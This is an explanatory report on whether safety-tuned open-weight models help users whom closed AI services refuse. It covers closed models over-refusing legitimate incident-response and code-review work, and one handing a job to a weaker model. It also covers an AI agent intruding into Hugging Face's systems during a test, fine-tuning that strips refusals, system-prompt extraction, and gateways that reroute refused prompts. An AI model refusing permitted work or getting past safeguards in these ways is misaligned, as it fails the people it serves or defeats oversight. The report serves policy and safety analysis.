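# Releasing safety-tuned open-weight models for users whom closed AI services refuse

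## What is a safety-tuned open-weight model, and which refused users is it meant for?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Its developer may or may not also publish the data and code used to make it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through a service where the developer can monitor, filter or cut off their use. Closed services refuse some requests and bar some users, and the people they turn away can often use an open-weight model with weaker safeguards instead. One proposed remedy is for leading developers to publish their own open-weight models with safety training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with its Llama models. Whether that helps depends on who the refused users are and what they do next. A security breach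 in July 2026 is an unusually well documented case.

That month, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own actions, and it left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to analyze the log with frontier models through commercial interfaces. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

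The disclosure did not name the closed models. A longer technical report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The refusals affected important work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes the same report and describes how the team used GLM-5.2 to decode the intruder's disguised traffic. A plain scan of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that were found in the decoded traffic.

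Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 because of refusals from the closed services. The model did the work, and because it ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs left the company's systems. That privacy would have been a reason to prefer a model the company could run itself even if Opus and Fable had answered everything.

It is unclear whether the team tested an American open-weight model and found it inadequate, or never considered one, before it turned to a Chinese model. The disclosure of 16 July mentions no American open-weight model, and Forlini and noze name only Anthropic's closed models among those the team tried first. The team may plausibly have chosen GLM-5.2 for its quality, since Tom's Hardware had put it at the top of the open-weight rankings, but the disclosure gives no reason. Most commentators also skipped the question. Sherman (2026), in *What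 the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, compares closed American models with open Chinese ones but leaves out open American ones. The incident is therefore good evidence that a refused user will move to an open model, but no evidence either way on whether that user would have chosen a safety-tuned American one.

The Hugging Face intrusion is also weak evidence about attackers, because no criminal had downloaded an open model to carry it out. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that no usage policy bound its attacker. That was true, and five days later OpenAI disclosed why. Its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test, running with reduced cyber refusals.

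A second case is less dramatic and perhaps more typical. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had released with a colleague. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) reports that the team asked coding tools running Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in its own code. According to the article, one stopped early and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model, so the team finished with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ng and Hugging Face both campaign for open models and had every reason to publicise these stories, but that doesn't make the refusals less real.

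### Refusal, over-refusal and displacement

A safeguard is anything that makes a model harder to use for harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its training data, running a separate classifier over prompts and answers, or monitoring accounts. A safety-tuned model is one that its developer has trained to refuse or safely handle requests that break the developer's policy. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as in both cases above.

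Some over-refusal is deliberate. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, it said it had set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", a statement The Stack reported alongside the Hugging Face story. A likely reason is that attackers can pose as defenders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defence work. Unless a provider checks who is asking, loosening its filter for every self-described defender also loosens it for impostors. OpenAI runs such checks through its trusted access programme, a form of verified access in which a closed service gives checked users answers that it refuses to the public. However, it admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack was over.

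Displacement is the movement of refused or excluded users from a closed model to another, less safeguarded one. It can be automated. For example, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, recommends among other options a gateway that detects refusals from a closed model and reroutes those prompts to a smaller, unconstrained model that the organisation controls. The user keeps using the closed service for most work. Security advisers are also turning displacement from an improvisation into a standing policy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* tells defenders to keep a local open-weight option for investigations, and Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, gave corporate security teams the same advice four days after the disclosure.

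### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are a file, and once someone has copied it, the copy runs without any connection to the developer. The developer cannot see prompts, suspend an account or force anyone to use a corrected version. It can remove the file from its download page, but existing copies will still work. Copies can also pass through other companies. According to noze, the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran was a compressed version published by Nvidia, so the weights had gone from Z.ai, a Chinese company, through an American chipmaker before they reached the defenders, and Z.ai could not see what the defenders asked.

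A closed model can be withdrawn, repaired and re-released because every user depends on the developer's servers. This happened to Anthropic's Fable 5, but it could not have happened to GLM-5.2, which is open-weight. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Tom's Hardware described Fable as "switched off". When the controls were lifted, Anthropic brought both models back with stronger safeguards.

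Users value open weights because they don't need the developer's approval to use them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses it, so bad users can run it as well as good ones.

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading them. This is a partial exception, because the host can log and filter what they do. Talos warns that shared hosting can bring back the filters a security team wanted to escape. But the host, not the developer, has this control, and a user who dislikes it can switch hosts or buy hardware to run the model.

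### Who the refused users are

The people whom closed services turn away differ in what they want and in how much trouble they will take to get it.

Both cases above involve legitimate professionals. They need material that looks harmful, such as working exploits, and they usually need it fast. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders under attack need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. Some professionals have not been refused outright but are not on an approved list. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI began earlier in 2026 to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says a few hundred organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and objects that nobody drawing up a list can anticipate who will be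 attacked next. Professionals will generally use the most capable model that answers them, but not all of them can do what Hugging Face did. Talos points out that hosting open models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations have neither the staff nor the hardware to switch during a crisis.

Casual misusers want something harmful and take the easiest tool that provides it. Talos says that attackers in general mostly don't need to strip a model's safeguards, because they "can just pick a model that doesn't refuse them." Default behaviour matters most for casual misusers. If the most convenient capable download refuses, some of them may give up, and others will try another model. Talos doesn't say how many casual misusers there are, and the share who would give up is unknown.

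Determined misusers will modify a model, or pay someone who can. The evidence about them is mostly assertion. Talos states that state-sponsored actors moved to self-hosted models after closed services banned them, but cites no case. SANS, a security training organisation, says more cautiously that threat actors are "likely already using" open models to get around commercial restrictions. What these actors could do with open models is growing quickly. In late July 2026, experts cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) thought that within months, easily modified open models could repeat what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. Brockman likewise puts open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability.

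Legitimate users and misusers sometimes use the same methods. A security team may strip the refusals from a model to study malware, just as a determined misuser would strip them to cause harm, and the developer cannot tell from the download which of the two it has served.

Many users of open models belong to none of these groups, because no closed service has refused them. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run production work on Chinese open-weight models, and Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* attributes this to cost, since those models are 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the American alternatives. Other users want to keep their data in-house. Some want control, which for Talos includes protection against a vendor's unannounced update changing a model's behaviour mid-process. Download counts include all these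 people as well as refused users, so a popular safety-tuned model may have displaced nobody.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Observers drew different lessons from the Hugging Face affair. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without issue. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted American companies to keep their safeguards and grade access by user. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. A safety-tuned open release is a different response from any of these. It leaves the closed service's refusals in place and puts a better-behaved model where the refused users are already heading. For that to reduce harm, four things have to be true:

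1. Refused users will go on to use some open-weight model.
2. Some of them will pick the safeguarded one over its rivals.
3. Those who pick it will leave its safeguards on.
4. The release adds little for people who take the safeguards off.

Later sections examine each link. The benefit depends on the first three multiplied together, so moderate doubts about each amount to a large doubt about the benefit. If, to use invented numbers, half of all refused users turn to open weights, a fifth of those choose the safety-tuned model, and half of those leave it unmodified, its safeguards would apply to one refused user in twenty.

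The events of July support the first premise well enough as it applies to professionals. Two teams were refused, and each switched to an open-weight model within the same job. They could also have done the work by hand or applied for verified access, and people with less expertise may well fall back on those options. ORF Middle East makes a much broader claim, that restrictions have "relocated the frontier rather than curtailing attacks". The two cases show that some defenders moved to open-weight models, but they provide no evidence of how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

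The same cases are evidence against the second premise or, at best, provide no evidence either way. Both teams ended up with Chinese models, and neither account mentions a safety-tuned American one.

Opus and Fable refused professionals because an attack log looks the same whoever submits it, and an open model with the same training would presumably refuse them too. The professionals would then either go elsewhere or remove the model's safeguards, which takes varying effort with open weights. A developer can avoid this by training the open model to refuse less than the closed service does, but then it will also answer more of what casual misusers ask. The strategy therefore depends on there being requests that professionals make and misusers mostly don't. There seem to be few of these in cybersecurity, though there may be more in other fields.

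For determined misusers, the argument depends entirely on the fourth premise, since they won't keep the safeguards and the release cannot divert them. The release matters here only for its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. That risk depends on the open pool, all the open-weight models that people can download at the time, which changes quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to then at 2.8 trillion parameters, followed within about a month, and Brockman was expecting another strong release at the end of August. The same safety-tuned model could have added a good deal to the pool in May and very little by September.

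## Why do frontier developers say they release open models?

In their long explanations of why they publish open-weight models, OpenAI and Meta write about customers, China and who should hold power over AI. Neither says it releases safety-tuned models to attract refused users who would otherwise use worse ones. That idea comes mostly from outside the companies, though some of their arguments come close to it. A developer who isn't thinking about refused users has little reason to build a model those users would choose.

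### OpenAI's reasons for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that open models would complement the company's hosted ones and speed up research, including safety research. It also says they would lower barriers for emerging markets and for smaller organisations without the budget or flexibility for proprietary models. OpenAI had worked with early partners on hosting the models in-house for data security and on fine-tuning them with specialised data. All these users either can't afford a closed service or want more control than one allows. The post doesn't mention anyone whom a closed service has refused.

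OpenAI made its geopolitical case the same day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It argued that strong open models would give "swing states" an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", and that the country whose models spread furthest would shape the standards that others follow. Applied to refused users instead of undecided governments, this argument for diverting governments from autocratic AI would be nearly the same as the one for safety-tuned releases, but OpenAI did not apply it that way.

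The commercial reasons are easier to find in the less formal statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email surfaced in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. It is the closest OpenAI has come to describing the mechanism behind safety-tuned releases, which is to fill a niche so that somebody else's model doesn't. But Altman wanted to deter competitors, and he said nothing in the passage about their models being less safe. If the tactic worked, it could still reduce harm by leaving fewer open models to misuse. There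 is little sign that it worked, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out within a year of gpt-oss.

By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight reasoning model. Altman then wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added, as Willison quotes him, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, calls gpt-oss a strategic response to open-source competition and notes that OpenAI declined to benchmark it against Chinese models. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on X that OpenAI had used only publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without revealing the techniques behind its paid ones.

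OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss* model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals. It also promised developers the same safety standards as its recent closed models. That promise makes sense for business customers but is unlikely to attract someone whom ChatGPT has just refused. Later that month, the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that many users were complaining about obtrusive safety mechanisms.

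OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to the gpt-oss models. In June 2026 its *Open models* page presented only the two gpt-oss models. Its release list from July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, published on 25 August, reports speed tests of OpenAI's own chip that still used gpt-oss-120b.

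OpenAI has a different offer for professionals whom closed AI services refuse. Its policy agenda, published on 3 June, supports wider "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence and does not mention open weights (OpenAI, 2026).

### Zuckerberg's essay

Meta's original reason for openness was commercial. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had to avoid being locked into a competitor's closed ecosystem that could restrict what Meta built. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes the passage. Meta then moved towards closed models and withheld the weights of its leading one, Muse Spark. On 10 August 2026 it partly reversed course and released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop. It also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to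 Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that distributing powerful models widely is itself a safeguard because it balances power. He reasons that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix weaknesses, and systems would end up more secure than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. His argument depends on defenders benefiting from a given model as much as attackers do, and in time. He answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models.

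Zuckerberg also cites Hugging Face as a company that relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Hugging Face's own disclosure described using them to analyse an attack log. Zuckerberg omits the most relevant detail here, that closed models had refused the work first.

Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He says most labs use alignment to enforce their own values, whereas Meta wants agents that share the user's goals within legal and safety boundaries. Neither company comes closer than this to addressing refused users. But his remedy is a model that refuses less, which Meta could supply just as well through a closed app. He also does not argue that the person writing the school letter would otherwise have turned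 to something more dangerous.

In the essay, Zuckerberg takes a relaxed view of some risks that a safety-tuned release would have to manage. He says labs should keep reducing the biological and chemical weapons risks in their models, but he puts more weight on controlling physical materials and would adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Adjusting at that point is harder with open weights, because people would already have the files. He gives Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. He calls the board independent but acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

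Zuckerberg also makes a geopolitical argument that American open models should be the best in the world, and that restricting foreign ones would only leave Americans with worse AI. He blames American developers' disadvantage partly on extra restrictions on training data. Reporters have looked for commercial motives. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wants to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report critics' objection that Meta has its own interest in everyone using its systems. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the essay leaves out advertising, the business that pays for Meta's computing.

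### The industry letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry signed a joint defence of open weights two and a half weeks before Zuckerberg's essay. Kimi K3 had just come close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese labs. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, was meant to prevent restrictions.

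The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are difficult to trace or reverse, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, they say, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Most of this argument is an analogy with open-source software, where outsiders find bugs and maintainers fix them. The analogy is weaker for a dangerous capability in a published model, since the developer can't make anyone install the fix.

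The signatories briefly warn policymakers against premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", but they give no evidence that restrictions would push innovation abroad. The claim also concerns where developers build models, and a person whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can switch to a Chinese model whether or not any American developer moves.

The letter's first version had a little over 25 signatories, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, as Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open-weight AI* reported. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by early August. The list includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face, Uber and Coinbase. Many signatories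 sell the chips, hosting and software needed to run open models, or save money by using such models. Signing did not commit any of them to releasing a model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that users pay only for the computing power to run them.

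Amodei has two main fears. The larger is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. For this fear, it doesn't matter whether the model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. His second fear is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, together with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because guardrails are very hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw a released model. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

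He asks for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

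Testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree to some of it because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. He says testing should determine whether open models are too risky, rather than anyone deciding in advance, and that methods such as modular training may make them safer.

Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

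Neither side offers much data. The Hugging Face affair supports the letter's claim about defenders in security, and Amodei's example is plausible in virology. Whether open release is a good idea probably depends on the field, so an open model that freely answers security professionals could be worth releasing even if one that freely answers virologists is not.

Amodei does not discuss refusals, although Hugging Face's report naming Anthropic's models came out the same day. Mandatory testing would apply equally to a safety-tuned American release and to Kimi K3. He proposes nothing for defenders whose requests closed models refuse.

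### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a different case against open weights when he reacted to Kimi K3 on X in July. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. If anyone can have a nearly equivalent model for free, investors have less reason to pay for the data centres and training runs behind the next one. He thought a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, and Scientific American quotes him calling that future "a dystopian hellscape". He also considered open-weight models effectively ungovernable. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Ball personally supports open models, and also points out that he works for OpenAI. OpenAI signed the industry letter soon after his post.

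In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the blog Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout (2026) answered Ball by arguing that a product doesn't become a state service just because it becomes a commodity. Linux is free, and companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. Stout argues that free substitutes are little threat to frontier models if customers keep paying for them, and that customers who stop have decided the premium isn't worth the price. Stout concludes that Ball can't claim both that frontier models are valuable and that open weights will wipe out investment in them.

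Ball could reasonably claim both, though. A frontier model may be worth a great deal and still never earn back its cost if a free near-equivalent appears a few months later, especially one trained on the frontier model's answers, which is how the White House says Moonshot built Kimi K3. Stout thinks labs should deal with copying by policing their own interfaces, where they can see suspicious accounts and query patterns. He extends this to misuse in general, since the firms that provide access are often best placed to detect it. This works for hosted models, but no provider monitors someone running the weights at home. He is more persuasive on defence, when he argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices and that local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review logs on that scale.

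Under Ball's economic argument, a company in OpenAI's position has a reason to keep any open release well behind the products it sells. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and it released GPT-5 within days. Meta likewise trained Glimmer by distilling its larger model, Muse Spark. Professionals whom closed services refuse want models closer to the frontier than these.

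### The displacement argument in print

Gomes (2026) makes a version of the displacement argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that restricting access to AI without offering a governed alternative shifts risk without reducing it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses on countries that lack the hardware to train their own models. If policy cuts them off from open weights, he expects more unofficial use, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies and a shift to providers outside Western regulation. People would move from partly auditable settings to ones with almost no oversight.

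He compares three policies. Restriction alone sends demand to shadow infrastructure, offshore providers and smuggling. Restriction with a governed alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud, keeps more people on systems that can be audited, though those who want to avoid oversight will still leave. He prefers the third policy, openness with hardware controls that let chips verify what is running on them.

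His evidence is indirect, because none of it measures what people do after a chatbot refuses them. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade export controls on hardware. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This is a kind of displacement, but many of those tools were presumably closed services such as ChatGPT, so some employees were moving towards a developer's safeguards.

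The paper is also awkward to cite in support of safety-tuned releases. Gomes accepts that people can strip a model's built-in safeguards cheaply, which is why he proposes hardware controls. The "governed alternative" in his second policy is a monitored service, so it resembles verified access more than it does gpt-oss. Without his hardware controls, a private computer running a safety-tuned model is itself an unsupervised setting.

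### Which motives would produce a model for refused users?

A release designed for users whom a closed service refuses would be close to the best open model available and would answer legitimate requests that the service blocks. Its developer would also replace it often.

Commercial motives give developers little reason to release safety-tuned open models for users whom closed services refuse. They favour a model that is useful but clearly less capable than the developer's paid products, and probably one that refuses cautiously, since its answers reflect on the company. Altman's idea of filling a niche before a rival does is the exception, but a model with no safeguards would fill the niche equally well.

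The geopolitical motive would serve refused users better. A company that wants the world to build on American models has to keep beating Chinese models on quality and price. Refused users now turn to those Chinese models, so they would benefit from the competition, though only by accident. But heavy safeguards would put off some of the people the company is trying to win, so it would be tempted to loosen the safeguards.

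The safety reasons developers give for releasing open models favor different kinds of model. If the aim is outside scrutiny, as in the industry letter, researchers can learn a good deal from a fairly weak model. Zuckerberg's aim of a balance of power requires strong models that do what their users ask. Only harm reduction, the belief that people will download a model anyway and should have a safer one available, leads directly to a safety-tuned model for users whom closed services refuse. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has stated this motive.

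Developers may want their open models to keep refused users away from rival models without saying so, since it would be odd to advertise a model to people their own service had refused. OpenAI's gpt-oss could divert these users whether or not the company meant it to. But a developer with this motive would need to keep its open model up to date, because a model can only keep people away from its rivals while it is competitive with them. By November 2026, gpt-oss had gone fifteen months without a successor.

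## Which safeguards can be built into the weights, and how well do they survive modification?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards built in during training are certain to come with them. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its outputs but leaves most of its knowledge intact. It can also limit that knowledge, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by confining that material to parts of the model that it deletes before release. OpenAI used refusal training and data filtering on gpt-oss. In its tests, further training removed the refusals almost completely, and reducing the biology data seemed to make little difference. Other researchers have had better results with stricter filtering, though they disagree about how long its effects last.

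### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a filter that removed harmful material from this text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI had built the filter for the earlier GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the company cut the amount of training data from several biology datasets by about half.

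After pretraining, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse. In this method, a model learns to reason about written safety policies before it answers. OpenAI also taught the models to prioritize the system message, set by whoever runs the model, over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. In theory, a company that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss can therefore add its own rules.

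The unmodified gpt-oss models refuse about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 97 to 99 per cent of the time, about the same as o4-mini. On OpenAI's harder test of long, realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini in most categories but still gave unsafe answers to about three in ten requests about non-violent crime.

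gpt-oss-120b was clearly weaker than o4-mini at protecting a deployer's own rules. It withheld the hidden system message in 83 per cent of users' attempts to extract it, against 99 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that developers may be less able to stop a jailbreak by writing instructions into that message. OpenAI also chose not to train the gpt-oss models' visible reasoning to look harmless, because models trained that way can learn to hide misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain material that the final answer leaves out, and anyone running the model can read it.

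### How OpenAI removed its own refusals

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. As part of this, they trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence about the worst case, because OpenAI had good reason to hope that the refusals would hold.

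OpenAI's test on gpt-oss-120b is weaker evidence about what an amateur can do, because OpenAI used its own training software, which few attackers can match. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes stripping refusals from frontier-scale models as uncertain and often damaging to performance. Both findings could be right, since a skilled team may avoid the damage a hobbyist would cause, and gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than a model like Kimi K3. But a casual misuser doesn't need the skill, because other people publish copies with the refusals already stripped.

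The results for data filtering were less clear. o4-mini and gpt-oss score about the same on general tests, but o4-mini's biology data had not been filtered in the same way. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models to compare knowledge alone, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were "not off trend". They also drew the more hopeful conclusion that if halving the data had weakened the model only a little, an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

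The comparison mostly tests the downsampling. It doesn't show what gpt-oss would have known without the filter for weapons-related material, and the team says retraining on the removed documents might still make the model more dangerous. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, because a model will probably still learn a fact that appears in forty papers if it reads twenty of them.

### Deep Ignorance

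By the summer of 2025, some developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), openly reported such an experiment. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed material much more thoroughly than halving a few datasets would.

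The pipeline starts with a list of suspicious terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and more than 90 per cent meet this test. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on examples of hazardous and ordinary text, which decides what to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught. This was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents and included a good deal of harmless science.

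The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects were no worse.

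The more important test was whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data, could restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

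The whole attack, ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A government or a well-funded group could afford many times that. Attacking a larger model would cost more, and an attacker also has to find the right papers. The experiment shows a large improvement over a very weak starting point, but the barrier is still modest in absolute terms.

Filtering also protects against accidental loss of safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered ones learned no more about biological threats. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. Many businesses fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they may remove a safeguard of this kind without meaning to.

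### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

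This limit matters more for models that can search the web, which gpt-oss can. The researchers reply that a person with a search engine could find the same pages, so the model adds little. That seems right for looking up a single fact. It is less convincing when the hard part is combining many papers and working out what went wrong in an experiment, because a model with good general reasoning could help with that even if it was never trained on the subject.

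Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or attempt a harmful task without precise information, whereas a scientific fact comes from few documents and is hard to reconstruct without them. If so, a developer can filter out parts of virology but will still need refusal training for harassment or fraud.

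The models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and never turned any of them into chatbots. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing biology from the harmless text that remained.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (March 2026) tried to reconcile this success with OpenAI's disappointing result. They call the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective, which goes a little further than a comparison of downsampled data can support, and they suspect that implementation details matter. Two of them led *Deep Ignorance*, so they have some stake in filtering. But they accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

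### How expensive is removal?

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 give different impressions of the cost, partly because they measure different things.

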